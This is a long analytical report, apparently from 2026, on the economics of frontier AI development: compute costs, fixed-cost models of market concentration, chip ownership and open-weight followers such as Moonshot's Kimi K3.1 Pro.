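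OpenAI has lost far more on its operations. The journalist Ed Zitron published its audited accounts for 2025, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists OpenAI's revenue for the year as $13.07 billion, its costs as $34 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud compute that year, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. You and Bye's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's revenue was running at just over $40 billion a year in August 2026. At that rate, a year's revenue would not have covered the planned spending on compute.

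### Training runs, experiments and customers

Before these accounts became public, researchers usually measured the cost of the frontier by the price of one training run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated how much of the hardware's useful life each run had taken up, then added that share of the hardware's cost to the cost of electricity. The estimates were about $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. The cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and on that trend would pass $1 billion by 2027.

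A simpler method multiplies the hours of chip time by a rental price. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 published rental-based estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra. The two methods' estimates for Gemini Ultra differ more than sixfold. Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay the rental price it charges others.

The rental method still gives a useful rough figure. A run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy one H100 for 475 years, or 4.2 million hours, which comes to about $8 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The informal estimate for a 2026 frontier model, 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is about 217 times as large:

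217 × $8.3 million ≈ $1.8 billion.

Newer chips do more work per dollar, so the true cost may be lower. But Epoch AI noted in May that rental prices had risen about 30 per cent during the year.

Even $1.8 billion is small beside a compute budget of $40 billion a year. Much of the rest goes on experiments. A new training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so developers test their ideas at several sizes and abandon many. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion on research and training and $2 billion on inference. Only a minority of the research and training money paid for the final runs of models that OpenAI released.

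Published figures rarely separate final runs from experiments in this way, but Anthropic's figures do separate the cost of serving customers from other compute costs. Epoch AI used press reports from before the company's S-1 filing to estimate that it spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training compute and $2.7 billion on inference. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving tokens to customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 27 per cent of the company's $8.9 billion bill for compute and infrastructure. The remaining $6.5 billion went mainly on research and training, though some may have gone on free users and other purposes. If all of it went on research and training, a $1.8 billion final run would be a little over a quarter of that half-year total.

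Research may soon need even more compute, because the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use also consume it. Epoch AI found in October that this usage, valued at customer prices, had been doubling roughly every month.

A developer could quickly become profitable by stopping most of this spending and selling the freed compute to customers, but rivals would overtake its models, usually within months. Research compute is a fixed cost because it doesn't depend on how much the company sells, but the company has to pay it again every year to keep up with rivals.

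### Why fixed costs favour a few developers

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) and *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek explain how a high fixed cost, combined with a low cost for each extra user, affects a market. Suppose a developer has a fixed cost of $15 billion a year and spends 50 cents on serving customers for every dollar of sales. With sales of $15 billion, its total cost per dollar of sales is $1.50. With $30 billion it is $1.00, and with $60 billion it is 75 cents. The larger company can therefore charge less than its rival and still make a profit.

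Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more can. If four developers each have a fixed cost of $15 billion a year, together they spend $60 billion a year building broadly similar models, whereas a single developer would spend $15 billion. Vipra and Korinek concluded in 2023 that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, but they expected intense competition between models behind the frontier. A monopoly would avoid the duplicated spending, but it could raise prices, and customers would have no other supplier to switch to.

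Frontier models also have economies of scope, which means one company can make several products for less than separate companies could. The same model can write software, summarise contracts and answer customers' questions. A general developer spreads its fixed cost over all these markets, while a company that trained a frontier model only for lawyers would have to recover the whole cost from them.

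Feedback from users could add to the advantage. A developer learns from users what they want and where its model fails, and can use this to improve the next version, which attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra warn that the market could tip, with a small early lead growing until one company has nearly the whole market. AI that speeds up AI research would be a more powerful version of the same loop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took this to be Anthropic's core business plan, and noted that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In its amended filing, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

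The accounts contain good evidence of economies of scale but less evidence that the market is tipping. OpenAI began with a large lead in users and revenue, but Anthropic overtook it in revenue in 2026. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Nolan reported that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. A company with a secure monopoly would not need to give up that revenue.

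Another copy of an ordinary program costs almost nothing, but a customer who uses an AI model ten times as much costs its provider roughly ten times as much, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Developers still benefit from economies of scale because their prices are well above the cost of serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on tokens for each dollar of revenue. If competition pushed prices down towards that cost, every developer would need far more sales to pay for its research.

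### How many developers a market can support

A simple model puts numbers on this. Suppose n developers divide a market's total revenue, R, equally. Each has a gross margin m, the share of revenue left after serving customers, and pays a fixed cost F each year. A developer at least breaks even if

m × R/n ≥ F,

so the largest number the market can support is about

n = mR/F.

With a margin of 0.5, revenue of $120 billion and a fixed cost of $15 billion,

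n = (0.5 × 120)/15 = 4.

Each developer has sales of $30 billion, keeps $15 billion after serving its customers and spends all of it on research. Now let the fixed cost triple to $45 billion while revenue doubles to $240 billion:

n = (0.5 × 240)/45 ≈ 2.7.

Only two developers can break even, because a third would make all of them lose money. The market has doubled in size but supports half as many developers as before.

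These inputs are round numbers, but they are close to the real ones. You and Bye put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year in August 2026. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent at an annual rate of about $13 billion on compute for purposes other than serving customers, excluding salaries. If the same proportion held in the third quarter, that rate had already reached about $29 billion. A margin of 0.5 may be too low, since token costs of 15 cents per dollar of revenue would allow a margin of 0.85 if Anthropic had no other cost of sales.

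| Assumptions | m | R | F | mR/F | Developers supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.5 | $120 billion | $15 billion | 4.0 | 4 |
| Fixed cost triples, revenue doubles | 0.5 | $240 billion | $45 billion | 2.7 | 2 |
| Higher margin | 0.85 | $120 billion | $15 billion | 6.8 | 6 |
| Research compute at the third-quarter rate | 0.5 | $120 billion | $29 billion | 2.1 | 2 |
| Both of these changes | 0.85 | $120 billion | $29 billion | 3.5 | 3 |

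The plausible range for 2026 is thus two to six developers, which is too wide for a forecast. The model is more useful for judging whether the number is rising or falling. The number falls whenever fixed costs grow faster than gross profit. In the first eight months of 2026, the two companies' combined revenue rose 3.5-fold, probably faster than their fixed costs, which would have made room for more developers. In the third quarter, however, Anthropic's revenue rose 47 per cent while its compute spending rose about 75 per cent.

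Equal shares are the least realistic assumption. If one company has half of the $120 billion market, it keeps $30 billion after serving its customers, while three others with $20 billion of sales each keep only $10 billion. The leader can spend $25 billion on research and still make a profit, but the others would lose money if they matched it. So in practice, F is whatever the richest competitor decides to spend. The economist John Sutton described this pattern in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). Where companies compete by spending on quality, a growing market can lead the same few firms to spend more instead of bringing in new ones.

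The model also has the same costs for all developers, although Google saves money by making its own chips, and a fixed margin, although four companies would probably compete on price more than two. It also leaves out copying. By learning from published methods or rivals' models, a follower can get close to the frontier with a much smaller F, and its cheap product then lowers m for everyone else.

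### Dividing the market between blocs

Fragmentation changes the calculation because a developer can no longer spread its fixed cost over the whole world. Suppose governments split the original $120 billion market into two closed blocs, with 70 and 30 per cent of the revenue. The larger has $84 billion and the smaller $36 billion:

(0.5 × 84)/15 = 2.8, which supports two developers

(0.5 × 36)/15 = 1.2, which supports one.

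The divided market has three developers, two in the larger bloc and one in the smaller, compared with four in the open market. But the smaller bloc now has its own developer, whereas all four might have been in the larger bloc in the open market. If the two developers in the larger bloc have equal shares of its market, the world HHI rises from 2,500 to about 3,350. Customers experience a bigger change than the world HHI indicates, because those in the smaller bloc have only one supplier and those in the larger bloc have two.

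Under the same split, the second market, where fixed costs have tripled, would have one developer in the larger bloc and none in the smaller. The smaller bloc's gross profit would be $36 billion, against a fixed cost of $45 billion, so its government would have to provide $9 billion a year to keep a developer at the frontier.

The finances are much worse for a bloc with only 5 per cent of revenue. In the original market, the bloc's customers spend $6 billion a year, which yields a gross profit of $3 billion. Its developer would therefore need a subsidy of about $12 billion a year, twice the bloc's total spending on AI. In the second market, the subsidy would be $39 billion.

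China does not fit the model easily. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Based on the two companies' August revenue, that would be roughly $10 billion a year, too little to support even one developer with a fixed cost of $15 billion. Yet China has several developers whose models are only months behind. Some have parent companies with other profits, and all can follow work that others have paid for.

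### Investors and long-term contracts

A developer doesn't have to break even every year if investors will cover its losses, as OpenAI's did in 2025. Anthropic has needed little such help. Mowshowitz calculated that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used a net total of only about $10 billion of investors' money since its founding. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, used Anthropic's example to argue that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier compute.

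That may be true for Anthropic, but a new company couldn't necessarily do the same. Anthropic built up its revenue when staying at the frontier cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and later a few billion. A company that started in 2026 would need tens of billions a year before it had any customers to show investors.

It would also have to reserve compute years ahead. By the end of September Anthropic had signed contracts worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. MarketWatch reported that $447.5 billion of this falls due before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion, so the next year's payments alone would take all of its revenue at that rate. From then until the end of 2030 the payments average about $116 billion a year.

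Anthropic's customers have committed to very little future spending. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay according to use, and in June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, as Kahn reported. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concluded that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for its compute commitments. The contracts will give Anthropic cheap compute that later entrants can't get if its revenue keeps growing, but they could push one of the few frontier developers out of the market if growth stops.

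### Who owns the chips

Most of this money goes to companies that also make models. In October, Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to cloud providers, including at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that such suppliers could put their own needs first and learn about its plans from the compute it orders. As Forlini pointed out, Amazon, Google and Microsoft also invest in Anthropic and buy access to its models. SpaceXAI is itself a frontier developer, yet it has rented an entire data centre, with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, to a competitor.

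Anthropic hopes to become less dependent on these companies by leasing dedicated data centres, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years. Partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings. The chip designer Broadcom is the largest potential source of finance for Anthropic's infrastructure, with $42 billion, followed by Google and Amazon.

Epoch AI calculated the five hyperscalers' 71 per cent share of the world's AI compute by tracking purchases of chips made by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. At the end of 2025 Google had about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth. If Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle divided the remaining 36 per cent equally, the five would contribute

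25² + 10² + 3 × 12² = 625 + 100 + 432 = 1,157

points to the HHI. Smaller owners would add little, so the ownership of AI chips probably falls below the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. A developer looking for compute has several large sellers to choose from, even though most of them are also its rivals.

The hyperscalers' share may keep growing because they can pay for chips with money from their other businesses, such as advertising, retail and ordinary cloud services. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion and reported that even this would not meet demand.

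### Most compute is still outside the frontier labs

The five leading AI developers probably had access to less than half of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic a million or more, and xAI, now SpaceXAI, between 600,000 and 700,000. Together these three had 20 to 30 per cent of the total. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory probably had another 15 per cent or so.

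These estimates are rough. Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose which advertisements and posts to show, and Google rents many of its chips to others, so it is hard to tell how much of their compute goes to frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, from September, puts Google DeepMind's compute anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The rest of the world's compute runs open-weight models, smaller developers' models, and systems for images, biology and recommendations.

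At the end of 2025 the world had enough chips for several more frontier developers, but new developers would have lacked the money to outbid the existing users. The companies best placed to enter are those that already own chips and have profits from other businesses. Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute two of them, Amazon and Microsoft, already devote to their own frontier models.

The spare capacity may not last, because the leading developers are expanding faster than the supply. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in that year. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic have 20 per cent between them and continue to grow at these rates. Their share rises by a third each year:

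20% × (4/3)^2.5 ≈ 41%

20% × (4/3)^5 ≈ 84%.

If recent growth continued, the two companies' combined share of the world's compute would double in two and a half years and reach about four-fifths in five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, since two years of data can't establish a trend. But Anthropic's heavy use of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter suggests that supply has become tight well before the two companies have half of the world's compute.

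Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, they can't keep growing faster than the chip industry. Sustaining fourfold growth after that would require total spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. Otherwise, one developer could expand quickly only by taking compute from another, and a newcomer would have to bid against companies that had reserved their supply years earlier.

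## Kimi K3.1 Pro: the cost of following the frontier

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, earns about $1 billion a year, less than Anthropic earns in a week. Yet Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights. High fixed costs may therefore limit how many companies lead without limiting how many stay close behind. This is the strongest argument against lasting concentration, and it depends on how much cheaper it is to follow than to lead.

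### Size, training and cost

K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. K3 is a mixture of experts that has 2.78 trillion parameters and uses 104.2 billion of them to process each token. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* compares K3 with V4 Pro, from Moonshot's Chinese rival DeepSeek, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token.

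After pretraining K3, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to make nine specialist versions, which differed in subject and in how long they reasoned. It then trained one model to imitate them all, according to the research notes *Kimi K3* on Hugging Face. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot kept the same base and ran far more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task at once, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the blog is a launch post, not a technical report. The post gives no figures for compute, chips or cost.

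The size of the base model allows a rough estimate. At six operations per active parameter per token, each trillion tokens of pretraining text needed

6 × (104.2 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Moonshot trained its previous model, described in *Kimi K2* (2025), on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training K3 on the same amount of text would have taken about 10²⁵ FLOP. Training it on 100 trillion tokens would have taken 6.3 × 10²⁵, about a twentieth of the informal estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a 2026 frontier model. With H100s at $2 an hour, these two runs would cost about $13 million and $87 million. Reinforcement learning adds to this, but even if it took as much compute as the larger run, the total would be about a tenth of the frontier estimate.

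In July, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Epoch AI reviewed more than 1,600 job advertisements from Moonshot and five other Chinese developers and found that the companies still relied on Nvidia but were exploring domestic alternatives.

Moonshot put the full weights on Hugging Face in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. Few people can run them at home, because 2.78 trillion parameters at 4 bits each take up about 1.4 terabytes, which needs the memory of at least 18 H100s.

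### Three months behind, or six

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as each major open-weight model on the Progress Index, a set of tests from the company Artificial Analysis. K3.1 Pro scored 337. Fable 5.1 had reached that level 52 days before customers of Moonshot's own service could use K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 64 days before the weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days before Raschka made the comparison on 3 December. By then the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so "three months" partly reflects the date of the comparison. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

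K3.1 Pro does better on other tests. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 at launch on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53. But a lag can shrink on one index simply because developers work hardest on the skills it covers. In June, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on the Intelligence Index and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. When the same analysis was repeated on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka's index still showed a gap of three months.

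Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), updated in September, put open models about four months behind closed ones on Epoch AI's general index and 4.4 months behind by the length of task they can complete. The task length for closed models had been doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means that the best closed models could handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as the best open models could.

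Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months covers only cybersecurity and is based on a different model, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published a week before K3.1 Pro came out, found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The top closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart caution in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

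In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI has since tested K3.1 Pro directly, and on 8 December its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well at attacking three simulated networks. Anthropic's Mythos 5 dates from June, about five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

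Part of K3.1 Pro's lag in cyber capabilities is deliberate. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because an open-weight model cannot be withdrawn once it is released. Constantin reports that a version trained with the material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, while the released version solved 81 per cent. The earlier K3 solved 33.3 per cent.

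How followers train may explain some of the rest. British and American government testers found K3 far behind the leading American models at turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The Decoder suggested that the reason might be distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Closed models often refuse to help with attacks, so a model trained on their answers would see few examples of how to carry them out.

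Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models in general. Before K3.1 Pro was available, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart report that closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek drew wide attention to how cheaply a lab could follow the frontier. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3 and put the cost of training it at $5.6 million, or 2.8 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. In January 2025 it released R1, which used reinforcement learning to make the model reason at length before it answered. Raschka puts R1 at 130 days behind the frontier, which is exactly the time between its release and that of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

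DeepSeek stated in its technical report that its $5.6 million figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded the purchase of the chips, because DeepSeek assumed a rental price. Many people still took it to be the price of catching up with OpenAI.

*Kimi K3*, from the newsletter Interconnects, attributes R1's success to DeepSeek moving to reasoning models faster than many American companies did. It attributes K3 to steady work on data, algorithms and tools that everyone already knew were important. K3 is therefore better evidence about following the frontier, since steady work is easier to repeat than a lucky change of direction. K3 still surprised people in the industry. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hadn't expected a Chinese model this close to the best American ones for at least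 another six months.

### Why following is cheaper

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a follower t years behind the leader needs r^(−t) times the compute the leader used to reach the same level.

The most recent estimate of r comes from Moonshot. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* repeats the company's figure that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as the previous generation. K2 came out in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026, so r is about 2.5. This is one company's progress, and some of it may come from adopting what others already knew. But it is close to an older estimate for the whole field. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance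 halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which makes r about 2.8. Its range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time puts r between 1.8 and 5.3.

| r | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 1 year behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 86% | 75% | 56% |
| 2.5 | 80% | 63% | 40% |
| 3 | 76% | 58% | 33% |
| 5.3 | 66% | 43% | 19% |

A follower three months behind therefore still pays about three-quarters of the leader's bill. For three months of progress to cut the cost to a twentieth, r would have to be 20⁴, or 160,000. If Moonshot did train K3 for a twentieth or less of what a leading developer spends, nearly all of the saving came from something other than those three months of progress.

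Avoiding failed experiments is probably the biggest part of it. In the first half of 2026 a final training run might have accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's research compute, so for every dollar spent on the run the company spent about three on other research. Suppose a follower three months behind needs only a tenth as many experiments, because it can see which ideas worked. With r = 3, it pays

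0.76 × (1 + 0.3) ≈ $0.99

for every $4 the leader spent, or about 25 per cent. With the same number of experiments as the leader it would pay 76 per cent.

Followers learn from publications which ideas worked, and Chinese developers publish a great deal. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that Moonshot released K3's weights with a detailed technical report and three of its training tools. The K3 report discusses the design of DeepSeek's V4, which had come out just over a month earlier. Before it built K3, Moonshot had also published a new way of connecting a network's layers that gave the same performance as the standard design with 20 per cent less training compute. Closed developers publish far less, but followers can still learn from their products what is possible, and so where to direct their research.

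Distillation saves compute in a different way, by training a student model on a teacher model's outputs. In its original form, the student learns the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, which contains much more information than the chosen token alone. Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't reveal all these probabilities, so a follower has to train on written answers instead. This still helps, because a model learning by trial and error may need many attempts to find one correct solution to a hard problem, while a good teacher can supply one straight away. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning from R1, to improve six smaller models, and found this more effective than applying reinforcement learning directly to a small model.

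Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models on Claude's answers. In February 2026 it accused Moonshot of collecting more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. It is unclear how much this contributed to K3. The distillation described in the research notes appears to use Moonshot's own specialist models as teachers. That would break no one's rules, but Moonshot would have had to train the teachers first.

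Better hardware matters less over a few months. If chips did 40 per cent more work per dollar each year, waiting three months would save about 8 per cent. But chip rental prices rose in 2026, and American export controls keep Chinese companies from buying the best chips freely.

Staff are also cheaper in China, where AI engineers earn about $57,000 a year, according to another article in Fortune (2026). But Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent more on compute than on everything else combined, so even free labour would have cut their costs by less than half.

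### Cheaper models and more developers

The OECD's policy brief contains the best evidence that followers keep the market open. Besides the rise from 9 to 47 in the number of developers, and from 2 to 8 in those offering the best performance at some price, the OECD found that prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Over 27 months that is a fall of about half each year. (Customers pay these prices to use models, so they say little about r, which concerns training.)

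A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a cheaper task. If an agent uses ten times as many tokens at a fifth of the price, the task costs twice as much, and the OECD warns that agents could raise the effective cost of AI in this way. The price difference between leaders and followers is also smaller per task than per token. Willison cites Artificial Analysis figures of $0.94 per task for K3 and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3.1 Pro's list price is $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That is half the price of Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, so OpenAI has evidently been willing to match a follower's price with at least one model.

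The OECD expects the risks to competition to grow. A few companies control the chips, cloud services, data and skills that developers need. Companies that own both cloud services and models can favour their own products, and leading developers can offer their most capable models only to selected customers. Open-weight models have lowered the cost of entry, but the OECD notes that widely used open standards can also tie users to a few companies.

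Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that use of frontier models is much less concentrated than the supply of their inputs. The HHI for model use is about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine equal firms and well below the threshold for high concentration. It is 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory, 8,100 for advanced packaging and 10,000 for the most advanced lithography machines. Moonshot adds competition among models, the least concentrated part of the chain, but still needs products from the most concentrated parts.

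### Many users, little revenue

Developers use Chinese models heavily when they can switch easily. Depending on how traffic is counted, Chinese models account for 56 to 61 per cent of it on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to hundreds of models through one account. Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* gives these figures and includes the caveat that consumer apps such as ChatGPT have far more traffic than OpenRouter.

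Revenue looks completely different. 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, lists the company estimates behind Epoch AI's finding that China's six leading developers earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Company | Revenue, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
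| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of model access and leave out some of their other AI business. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated DeepSeek's revenue at only $500 million, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). The HHI by revenue for these eight companies is about 4,350. Including Google and other American developers would lower it, but it would probably remain well above Akimitsu's index of usage.

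Open weights help a model spread but make it harder for its developer to charge for it. On 26 August Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash and offered it on OpenRouter at half price. Within a day, 12 other companies were running it for customers, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. 张 reports that Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88 to 22 per cent in 20 days. Total use of the model grew by 17 per cent, but Z.ai's daily volume fell by 70 per cent. DeepSeek gets only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on its models.

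Moonshot has tried to avoid this with K3's licence. Companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year must sign a commercial agreement before they offer K3, and Moonshot has reportedly asked the big American clouds for up to 30 per cent of their revenue from it. Moonshot may not be able to enforce the licence, because courts haven't settled whether anyone owns the copyright in a model's weights.

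Sales alone cannot pay for much research. Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) cites Rhodium Group's estimates that gross margins are about 45 per cent at DeepSeek, 26 at Z.ai and 18 at MiniMax, compared with 65 at Anthropic. If Moonshot had DeepSeek's margin, it would keep about $450 million a year after paying the cost of serving its customers. Anthropic's annualised third-quarter spending on research compute was about 64 times that amount. In the mR/F model, Moonshot can break even only if following the frontier costs less than 2 per cent as much as leading it.

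For now, investors make up the difference. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 9 billion yuan in all of 2025. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion to $50 billion over the same period. But all the money the four companies raised would cover less than a year of Anthropic's research compute. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's total investment in AI infrastructure at only 15 to 20 per cent of the American level. The large Chinese companies are also under strain. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion a year later.

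### Gahntz's four scenarios

Whether these companies become profitable depends partly on whether customers will pay extra for a model that is a few months ahead. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) builds four scenarios for the AI market by varying how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| | Interchangeable models | Models that differ |
|---|---|---|
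| **Little capital needed** | *Generic AI*: models are cheap, and most of the value goes to applications | *Specialized Frontiers*: companies with their own data lead in particular fields |
| **Much capital needed** | *Brent Crude AI*: a few large producers sell nearly identical models, and infrastructure owners gain most | *Big AI*: each generation costs more, and a few companies earn oligopoly profits |

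Gahntz argues that, of the four scenarios, only Big AI would justify the frontier developers' valuations. Suppliers of chips and compute do well in all four, so even a market with many developers like Moonshot would leave a lot of power with Nvidia and the large cloud providers.

K3.1 Pro fits more than one of these scenarios, because the capital required depends on what counts as competitive. Staying at the frontier takes tens of billions of dollars a year, but training a model that is two or three months behind may take hundreds of millions. Mozilla found that open and closed models could both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. For a customer with only such tasks, the market already resembles Generic AI. But a bank defending itself against attackers who use newer models would have good reason to pay for a frontier model.

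Revenue suggests that many customers do pay for frontier models. If models were fully interchangeable, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not earn ten times as much as six companies whose best models are only months behind. Some of their customers may be paying for reliability or security, or to avoid depending on a Chinese supplier. Either way, Big AI currently describes the revenue better than it describes the benchmarks.

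### If the frontier closes

A leading developer could try to stay further ahead of its followers by keeping its best model private. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier with private models. If a leader held each model for six months before releasing it, and followers matched it three months after its release, they would be nine months behind.

Withholding would lower a follower's compute bill. At r = 3, a follower nine months behind pays 3^(−0.75), or about 44 per cent of what the leader paid, instead of 76 per cent. But it would have no answers to distil from and much less evidence about which ideas work, so it would have to run more of its own experiments. The leader could also use the private model to speed up its own research. If the speed-up were large, followers would fall further behind with each generation, even if they could copy old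 models cheaply.

The leading labs are unlikely to withhold their best models entirely, because they need the revenue. Anthropic owes about $70 billion for compute by September 2027 and can't earn that money from a model no one is allowed to use. If it kept its best model private, OpenAI or Google could release a similar one and take its customers. The labs are more likely to offer their best models only to selected companies, which would bring in revenue and make distillation much easier to police. Followers would probably then survive in the ordinary market but drop out of the most demanding one.

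If Moonshot stopped releasing its models openly, it might become more profitable. It already sells access to them, and keeping the weights private could stop other hosts from undercutting it. But it would lose much of the publicity and trust that free downloads bring. Other Chinese developers would lose its technical reports and tools, and if they all stopped publishing, each would have to pay for more of its own experiments.

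Hosting companies, researchers and governments that rely on open weights would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would soon be out of date. If the task length of closed models kept doubling every 5.5 months, a year without new open releases would multiply the existing gap in task length by about four and a half. According to Mozilla, the US government considered banning open-weight models during the summer and decided against it. Continued publication now depends mostly on a handful of Chinese companies, whose investors may eventually want the revenue that currently goes to other hosts.

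## American controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has limited which AI chips Chinese companies, including AI developers such as Moonshot, can buy. Since 19 November 2026 it has also limited how many they can rent in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these export controls.

### Why Washington can control chips made in Taiwan

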